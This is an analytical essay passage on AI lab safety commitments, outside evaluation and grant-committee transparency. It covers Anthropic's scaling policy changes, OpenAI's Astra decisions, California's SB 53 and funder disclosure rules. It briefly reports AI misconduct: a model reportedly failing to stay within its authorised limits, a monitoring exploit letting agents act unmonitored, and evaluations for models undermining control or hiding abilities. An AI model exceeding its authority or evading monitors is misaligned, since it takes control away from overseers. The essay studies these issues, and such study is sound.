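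Vague wording makes it easier to change course. The committee can reply that its friends are well connected and will hire quickly, and nobody can use the phrase "fast enough" to prove otherwise. Reasons written after the fact are also unlikely to guide the next vote, because they didn't influence the last one. Even a team that proves the committee contradicted itself may get nothing, because it can't force the fund to pay.

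An organization can limit its later choices by promising in advance what it will do under certain conditions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the best-known promise of this kind in AI safety.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, calling it "a public commitment to a concrete framework" that would evolve over time. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model gained certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need the next level of safeguards. The company promised to stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, calls this promise "perhaps the most notable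 aspect" of the policy.

The promise allowed an exception from the start. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act.

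Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of changes since 2023, usually with reasons. These are some of the requirements that Anthropic loosened:

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | Its published reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of every three | Teams were testing often rather than well |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more commitment to define the next level's tests by the time it had models at the current level | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
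| 2.2, May 2025 | Third-level security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affected the risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more general promise to pause | Pausing alone could leave the world less safe |

The table leaves out changes that made the policy stricter, such as a new threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Although each reason sounds sensible on its own, Anthropic tended to loosen requirements at about the time they became hard to meet. According to its updates page (Anthropic, 2026), the company extended the testing interval after finishing one round of tests three days late. It removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers in the same month the standard took effect.

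### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had expected each threshold to give it a clear moment to persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, and it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

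Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". If Anthropic paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

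Holden Karnofsky, who had cut back Open Philanthropy's write-ups ten years earlier, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gave another reason for it, which is relevant to any promise of this kind. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, which he thought would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models hadn't crossed them. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

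A company that finds its promise too burdensome can break it or decide that the condition that triggers it hasn't been met. The second is much harder for outsiders to detect. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it didn't use the finding to avoid explaining itself.

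The two explanations for version 3.0 also differ in emphasis. The official one gives politics a large part, while Karnofsky wrote that the bad political outlook was not new and that the change was mainly about fixing design flaws. He had started pushing for the change in February 2025, before Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2, both of which kept the promise. So for a year, the published policy contained a pledge that one of the main people working on it wanted to drop.

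In place of the general promise, Anthropic now says it will delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor and can't make a strong case that the model is safe. The second is when all its competitors at that level can make such a case and Anthropic can't match them. Anthropic judges whether either situation has arisen. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and disclose noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the last report.

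Anthropic has therefore replaced much of a promise to act with a promise to explain. Karnofsky's best evidence that this can work comes from a report on safeguards that the company published in May 2025. When staff later considered changing the filters that block dangerous requests, someone would often point out that "we'll have to explain why" in the next update. The mechanism worked as intended here, though the account comes from the new policy's chief advocate. It also concerns much smaller decisions than whether to delay a major model, and in these cases leaving the filter alone might well be easier than giving an awkward explanation.

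### Did Anthropic break its word?

The critics base their case on how Anthropic's staff described the policy when it was new. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a sceptic in 2023 that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the sceptic evidently hadn't read them. Hubinger also cited a commitment to work out, by the time Anthropic reached the third level, what would halt scaling beyond it. That commitment sounds very much like the one Anthropic dropped in March 2025, shortly before it activated its third-level safeguards.

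Oliver Habryka said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company's future decisions. *RSPs are pauses done right*, by an Anthropic researcher, presented such policies as the concrete alternative to pause campaigns, which seemed to lack a coherent plan. People who believed this had a reason to work for Anthropic, or at least to stop criticising those who did. Anthropic has since withdrawn the promise, but it can't return the goodwill it gained.

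Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. He also granted that people could easily have taken it as a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post was less forgiving, noting that Karnofsky himself had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

By Anthropic's account, it withdrew its promise to pause before any model had required a pause that it couldn't avoid by adding safeguards. If so, the promise didn't fail at its first test, which is the usual complaint. Withdrawing the promise early was more honest than breaking it on the day of a release, but a promise doesn't protect the public much if its maker can withdraw it when it is about to be tested. The old wording did make withdrawal somewhat harder, since it took more than a year of work and led to headlines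 about weakened safety commitments.

### The defence of an open change

Williams and Freund were unhappy with version 3.0 at first but later came to support it. They think keeping the promise would have meant either pausing and falling behind, or using the exit clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate the danger. They preferred that the company drop the promise and explain why. They also thought it could have made more promises that were easy enough to keep, such as requiring the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability.

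thezvi agrees that admitting the change was better than breaking the promise silently. He adds that a good reason for breaking a promise doesn't cancel the consequences, one of which is that people should put less weight on the next one. This seems right, and it doesn't conflict with the defence. Someone can believe every word of Anthropic's explanation and still conclude that its future promises will last only as long as it finds them reasonable.

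The explanation also gives outsiders more to check. Version 3.0 set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", and readers noticed that this could refer to either overall progress or researchers' productivity. Within six weeks Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which outsiders could see was close to the threshold. Anthropic announced the same month that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report.

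Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay, so readers can see how far the company falls short of his advice.

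thezvi had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks may or may not count. It is at least some evidence that the company will slow down without a rule requiring it to, although it can also speed up again without breaking one.

Small goals are easier to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal that by January 2027 it would find ways round its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete in October and keeps the original wording. An outsider can therefore confirm that Anthropic didn't make the goal easier, but has to take Anthropic's word for the result.

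### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which makes the Trust the closest thing the company has to an internal enforcer. Its formal powers are mostly public. The trustees hold a special class of shares that entitled them to elect one of the company's five directors, then two, then three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The design called for five trustees with no financial stake in the company (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). In the same announcement, Anthropic disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it didn't say how large.

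That gap has mattered less since Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public and listed the following month. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe the voting rights of those shares.

The names of trustees and directors are public too. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee. Later that year Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, joined the board, and Anthropic said that directors chosen by the Trust now formed a majority. The board had six members when Anthropic announced the previous board appointment, so if nobody left before Narasimhan joined, the Trust had chosen at least four of the seven directors.

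These announcements describe people's careers but don't explain why the trustees chose those people over others. The trustees' advice is also private, so readers have no stated reasons to hold them to. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 gives the company's reasons at length but doesn't mention what the trustees thought of dropping the promise to pause. They may have welcomed the change, decided it wasn't worth contesting, or objected and been overruled, which is possible because the board only has to consult them.

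thezvi called the Trust better than nothing but a missed opportunity, and doubted, given its members and Anthropic's past conduct, that it deserved much confidence. The way it renews itself doesn't help. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company they oversee, as Anthropic noted when it announced an earlier appointment.

The Trust has gained some power since then. Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, lets it request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. The Trust must also approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its competitors are just as dangerous. With a majority of the board, the Trust's appointees could presumably also replace the chief executive, though they would need to explain the decision to staff better than OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

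### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version defines "High" and "Critical" levels of ability in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well.

OpenAI published a good deal of its reasoning about GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported on August 7, 2026 that the company couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level, and that it had paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI called Astra its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks and said it had kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold until August 28. The version it began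 releasing on September 3 refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

An outsider can check that this sequence roughly fits the framework, with controls during development and more at release. Checking whether the safeguards were good enough is much harder, because the framework leaves that judgment to OpenAI.

The public knows far less about GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28 Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because in internal tests it hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. That reason came out through reporters, without the tests or a pass mark. It also doesn't match any of the three dangers for which the 2025 framework sets levels, so readers can't tell whether a published rule stopped the release or executives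 used their own judgment.

OpenAI may well have been right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But if it later releases a successor that oversteps its limits half as often, nobody outside the company could say whether the new model had met the standard that Astra failed. Axios had reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the framework may change before anyone can make the comparison.

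### California's duty to explain changes

Neither company had to write its original policy, but since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework. The law covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue, including that of their affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, these companies must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" the framework and review it at least once a year.

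The act also requires a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new framework "and a justification for that modification within 30 days", as quoted by another law firm, DLA Piper (2025). DLA Piper points out that the act doesn't define a material modification. The act doesn't set a standard for the justification either, so a company could write only that the change reflects its evolving understanding of the risks. A company could also release a model under the new framework and explain the change afterwards, within the 30 days. Anthropic's own policy is stricter about timing, because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

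Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which means a regulator can ask for it later.

The state's Attorney General enforces the act through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). The maximum is $1 million per violation, about 17 hours' revenue for the smallest company these rules cover. A fine of that size won't determine whether a company delays an important model, but a public finding that the company broke its own safety framework might harm it more.

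If the promise to pause had been in a framework under SB 53 in February 2026, Anthropic could still have dropped it by publishing the new version and its reasons, as it did on the day of the change. The act makes it illegal for a company to ignore its framework while the framework is in force, but allows the company to change it publicly. The act also gives lawyers a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the framework.

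Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the framework is weaker than the policy and puts no binding limits on how Anthropic uses its models internally. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how a company manages the risks of internal use, but an accurate description need not limit that use. If the promises that matter are in the voluntary policy, the state may have no power over changes to them.

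The act seems to have led to no public penalty in its first eleven months, so companies still don't know how much change counts as material or how little justification is enough. They may never find out, because a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that leaked in the autumn of 2026, would override significant parts of state AI law.

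## Rules that limit what is disclosed, to whom and when

A fund can publish part of its reasoning and withhold the rest, much as California lets AI developers do with their safety frameworks. It has to decide what to disclose, whose names to attach, who may read it, and when. The committee of five could publish its doubts about hiring straight away, keep its votes private, and show the reviewers' letters only to an auditor.

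### Content: totals and a few explanations

In August 2026 EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, which has much the same scope as the Long-Term Future Fund. It started with about $1 million and expects most of its grants to be under $150,000. EA Funds promised to list public grants in its database and to publish regular reports, quarterly at first, with the first before the end of 2026. The reports will give totals by subject and grant size and explain why the fund made some representative grants. If the fund and a grantee conclude that a grant should stay private, it will count towards the totals but won't appear in the database. EA Funds asked people to judge the fund by its reports rather than by the announcement.

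This rule keeps some of the value of the old write-ups for much less work. Totals can also show what write-ups of successful grants leave out, such as how often a fund rejects applications. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, or 50% excluding those it rejected at the first screening. It therefore screened out about a quarter of applications early, which is useful to know when deciding how long to spend on a proposal.

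Under this rule, readers get no explanation of a particular grant unless it is one of the representative ones. They also can't learn much from a typical grant about whether this fund is worth supporting, because the fund expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few great successes to make up for the rest. Readers would learn more from the kind of random sample that Grilo proposed, weighted towards larger grants.

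Totals can also reveal private grants. Suppose the database lists three governance grants totaling $150,000, and the report counts four totaling $210,000. Anyone can subtract to find a private grant of $60,000. Statistical offices address this by withholding figures for very small groups. The fund could combine subjects until each total covered at least five private grants, but with $1 million to spend, it may not make five in a quarter and might have to report them once a year.

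### Names: signatures and pseudonyms

A fund that publishes its reasons without naming the evaluators can still give readers most of the explanation and, if the peer review trials are a guide, keep most of its evaluators. However, readers can't hold a particular evaluator to what that person said before.

Manifund gives budgets to people called regrantors, who each decide alone how to spend them. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, with the amount and reasoning for each. The grants total $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. Regrantors can sign their explanations more easily than committee members can, because doing so doesn't reveal a colleague's vote or discourage anyone from changing sides in a meeting.

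Oliver Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, lets evaluators use a pseudonym and keep it from round to round. Readers could then check how often an evaluator called Heron, for example, had been right, but not whether Heron shares a house with an applicant. A pseudonym therefore preserves an evaluator's track record but removes most of the protection against favouritism, unless someone trustworthy knows who the evaluator is. Habryka warns that new funders are less likely to give pseudonymous evaluators money to allocate, because funders can't look them up elsewhere.

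### Audience: who can read an assessment on Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons shares most of its reasoning with funders and evaluators rather than the public. Its S-Process depends on that reasoning, because funders use it to decide whose judgment to follow.

An evaluator may expect each extra dollar to do less good as a project gets more money. Suppose she rates a research team's first $150,000 at 10 per dollar and its second $150,000 at only 4, because she doubts the team can hire fast enough. She rates $100,000 for another project at 7. If she had $150,000 to allocate, she would give it all to the team. With $250,000, she would also give the other project its $100,000. She would need $400,000 to fund the team's second $150,000 in full.

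The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that an algorithm goes through the evaluators in turn, distributing each one's share of the money according to the ratings. The "S" in "S-process" stands for "simulation", because funders can simulate many ways of delegating their money before choosing one.

On Lightcone Commons, funders rank evaluators in much the same way. A funder might follow one evaluator until her next recommendation looks worse than another evaluator's first. Two funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if one has $3 million and would give up to $200,000, and the other has $1 million and would give up to $300,000, the larger funder pays $150,000 of the first $200,000 and the smaller pays $50,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $100,000 alone.

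The ratings show that the evaluator values a second year less, but not why. To learn her reasons, funders need her written assessment, which the platform encourages but doesn't require. By default, all funders and evaluators can see her ranking of projects, but she chooses which of them can read her assessments. According to Lightcone Commons, interested funders can see every application and almost every evaluation before they commit any money. Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust one of the evaluators should set aside about ten hours for reading and for watching recorded debates.

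This arrangement keeps some of the main benefits of explaining decisions, because evaluators can be frank about named people and their colleagues can correct them before any money is given. But access to the platform depends largely on wealth. Its launch announcement invited anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year to join. Longview Philanthropy's private *Frontier AI Fund* similarly offers its report on past grants to potential donors of more than $100,000. People who have seen the same test design fail are more likely to be researchers than rich donors.

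A small audience can also encourage conformity. At the platform's 2% rate, an evaluator whom funders trust with $1 million earns $20,000. If she knows that the largest funder loves ambitious projects and dislikes lobbying, she has a reason to write what that funder wants to read. Other evaluators can challenge her, but they are trying to attract the same funders.

Habryka expects more evaluators to restrict their assessments if the platform gains so many funders that privacy becomes a problem. A leak does become more likely as the number of readers grows. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking an assessment, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 20 readers and 63% with 100.

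### What applicants and the public see

Applicants have less control over who reads about them. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says that, by default, funders, evaluators and people with budgets for immediate grants can all see an application. Any of them may show it to outsiders for advice, or say publicly that the person applied. A graduate student who hopes to work for a ministry might reasonably hesitate to apply. She can leave out sensitive facts and ask evaluators to contact her for them, but they may still disclose that she applied.

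Evaluators don't usually show an assessment to the applicant, who may be the best person to spot a factual error. In 2019, for example, the EA Hotel's founder corrected one of Habryka's objections. One good reason to withhold assessments is that applicants could learn from them to write what evaluators want to read. Lightcone Commons complains that few signs of a good grant are hard to game. But an evaluator could send the applicant the factual claims without the judgments, which would allow corrections without revealing much.

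Some applicants may have no assessment to read. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, writes that evaluators faced more than 200 applications and were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round. That is about nine minutes per application, before any meetings. He spent longer and still felt short of time. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their areas, and he planned to do so.

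That is a sensible way to use specialists, but an applicant who gets nothing can't tell whether six people rejected her project or nobody opened it. The platform could tell her how many evaluators rated it. This would take almost no work, wouldn't reveal anyone's opinion, and would help her decide whether to rewrite the proposal or resubmit it unchanged.

The public sees what participants choose to release. Funders may publish their grants, and evaluators may publish their rankings, including how much of each recommendation was funded. By mid-November 2026 the platform had announced that the first round's grants were decided and was inviting visitors to read a report on them. On December 1 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, promised his readers an update on his own top picks, with a focus on Lightcone Commons. Evaluators can therefore reach a wider audience if they want one, but the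 public will hear mostly from those who like writing for the public.

### Outside reviewers who see the full record

A body can also let a trusted outsider read the confidential material and publish a judgment of it. This keeps an independent check on the evidence, but readers can't examine the material themselves, so they need to know what the reviewer saw and who could stop the reviewer from speaking publicly.

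OpenAI has given METR several sets of terms. In November 2025, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it could freely publish anything based only on information that was public by then. OpenAI could have legally blocked conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information. METR said it hadn't changed any conclusions after OpenAI's review, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

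That warning is more useful than the assurance before it, because a veto can influence a reviewer who knows about it even if the company never uses it. The veto may well have changed nothing METR wrote, but readers have only METR's word for that.

Evaluators then got deeper access but, in one respect, less freedom to publish. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The reviewers said they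 expected more transparency in future.

Hidden redactions make a clean report less reassuring. Suppose reviewers find a serious problem in 30 of every 100 reviews, and companies get half of those problems removed from the reports by calling the evidence sensitive. The public then sees 85 clean reports, and 15 of them, more than one in six, omit a serious problem. These numbers are invented and don't describe OpenAI. If reviewers could mark every redaction, readers would at least know where to ask questions. A mark alone wouldn't prove that anything was wrong, because many redactions protect real secrets.

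On September 12 Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise of independent evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees. Two months later OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* outlines rules on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and when assessors may publish. OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

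Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods used to control them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI remove confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI honours these terms, they are much better than the summer's. Somebody still has to decide whether an embarrassing fact is also confidential, so a process for settling disputes would matter.

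The access is narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they talk in any depth, which may deter employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

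Relying on a company for access can threaten a reviewer's independence, though payment is the more familiar threat. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR says that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. That removes one reason to please the companies, but METR still needs their permission for internal access, and a company could refuse to invite it back. METR's list describes most of its assessments as partnerships. The exceptions include assessments of several models that anyone can download from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

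A small fund can remove much of this pressure more easily than an AI company can. Its trustees could choose the reviewer, pay a fixed fee in advance and rule out a second term, so the reviewer wouldn't lose future work by writing a harsh report. The committee could correct factual errors and protect private information, but it couldn't block a conclusion or hide how many passages it had removed.

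### Timing: while the decision can still change

A delayed explanation lets people judge a committee, but it may come too late for them to correct the decision. Suppose the research team spends its $150,000 evenly over a year, and the fund publishes its reasons one month after the end of each quarter. If the grant was made on the first day of the quarter, the team will have spent four months' money, or $50,000, before the reasons appear. If it was made at a random point in the quarter, the team will have spent about $31,000 on average. A specialist who then spots a flaw in the test design could still save most of the money.

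The Long-Term Future Fund's report on January 2022 to April 2023 came too late for objections to change some of the grants it covered. Someone with a good objection to a one-year grant from January 2022 would have read the reasons only after the project had ended, though the objection might still have improved the next grant.

Publishing quickly doesn't help if the fund has already sent all the money. The committee could pay half at the start and the rest after outsiders have had a few weeks to respond. The team would then be less certain of getting the second payment, and a small organisation may struggle to hire on half a year's money. The fund could reduce the problem by promising to withhold the second payment only if somebody showed that the project couldn't work as planned.

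Delaying disclosure does less harm when the people who can fix a problem already know about it. METR and Redwood found an exploit that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI received the full report, while the public summary came out on October 22, about ten weeks after the review ended. Publishing the details immediately would have helped attackers more than defenders. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. The delay therefore protected OpenAI's systems but left the public unable to press for a faster repair.

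A grant is different because the person who knows about the flaw may be a stranger to the committee, which then can't send them its reasons privately.

A funder can publish names and votes later than reasons, because a specialist can explain why the test design will fail without knowing who liked it. The fund could publish its reasons within weeks and hold back individual scores until the results are known, or for a fixed period, as the Federal Reserve does with its transcripts. It should give a copy of the scores to someone outside the fund on the day of the decision, so that nobody can revise their forecast afterwards.

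### A rule for the five-person committee

The committee could require each member to publish their vote and a signed explanation. It could instead publish one unsigned explanation for each grant, with a register of members' ties to applicants and reviewers. Or it could publish only the recipient, amount and date of each grant, and have an outsider read the files and report on them.

In the table, **E** marks entries based on evidence, most of it from outside AI safety, and **A** marks entries based on argument.

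| | Full signed reasons | Unsigned group reasons and interests register | Outcome only, with outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | High; funders cut back because of it (E) | Less writing, but members must agree on a text (A) | Little writing, plus the reviewer's fee (A) |
| Finding evaluators | Harder; more reviewers refused when a journal named them (E) | Little change when journals published reports with optional names (E) | Few reasons to refuse (A) |
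| Quality of decisions | More preparation but fewer questions at the Federal Reserve; more mistakes in the laboratory (E) | Fewer mistakes in the laboratory when outsiders saw only the joint decision (E) | Depends on whether members try to impress the reviewer (A) |
| Acceptance by outsiders | Signatures may add little to the reasons (A) | Higher in a Swedish experiment when representatives justified a closed decision (E) | Depends on trust in the reviewer (A) |
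| Catching favouritism | Readers can compare a member's reasons over time, but may not know his friends (A) | Readers can see ties, but not who voted for whom (A) | The reviewer can see both, if free to report them (A) |
| Bought votes | A buyer can check what it paid for (A) | A buyer can't check (A) | A buyer can't check unless someone leaks (A) |
| Correcting a grant in time | Anyone can object if publication is quick (A) | The same, with less detail (A) | Unlikely if the review is annual (A) |

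Unsigned group reasons look like the best starting point for this committee. They keep the explanation that applicants and specialists need, and avoid the effects of naming evaluators that researchers have measured most directly. They are weak on refusals, confidential references and votes, so the committee could add a small outside review for those. The full rule might work like this:

1. Before scoring, members declare their ties to applicants and reviewers. The fund publishes the register in broad terms, such as "close personal tie", and members with such a tie don't vote on that grant.
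2. On the day of the decision, the fund gives all scores and votes to the outside reviewer. The applicant gets the draft reasons and a week to correct facts.
3. Within a month, the fund publishes an unsigned page with the amount, the main reason for the grant, the main doubt, the 40% forecast and what would count as a useful result.
4. The team gets half the money at the start and the rest six weeks later, unless an objection shows that the project can't work as planned.
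5. Each year the reviewer reads 20 randomly chosen files, including refusals and private grants, and publishes a judgment of them.

The former supervisor gave the warning about the team leader in confidence, but if the page mentions that the committee relied on a confidential reference, readers may guess that the reference was bad, just as the team is trying to hire. The fund can avoid this by putting the same notice on every page, saying that it may have used confidential references and that the reviewer can see them. Readers then can't tell which grants were affected, but the reviewer can report that confidential information decided, say, six of the 20 cases.

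Step 1 can also reveal votes by accident. Suppose two of the five members don't vote on a grant and the committee's rules still require three votes in favour. If the team gets the money, everyone knows the other three all voted for it. The committee should require only a majority of those taking part, so that two votes to one would be enough.

If each file took the reviewer five hours at $150 an hour, the annual review would cost $15,000. That is 0.3% of a $5 million budget, but 1.5% of the $1 million the Transformative AI Fund started with. A fund that small might reasonably have the review done every second year.

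Finding a reviewer could be harder than paying for one, because people who understand the research often know the applicants. An experienced grantmaker from medical research could check whether the committee followed its rules and held friends and strangers to the same standard. She would need help to judge whether the team's tests could catch a model hiding its abilities. The trustees could pay a specialist from outside the committee's circle to read only the parts of the files about those tests.
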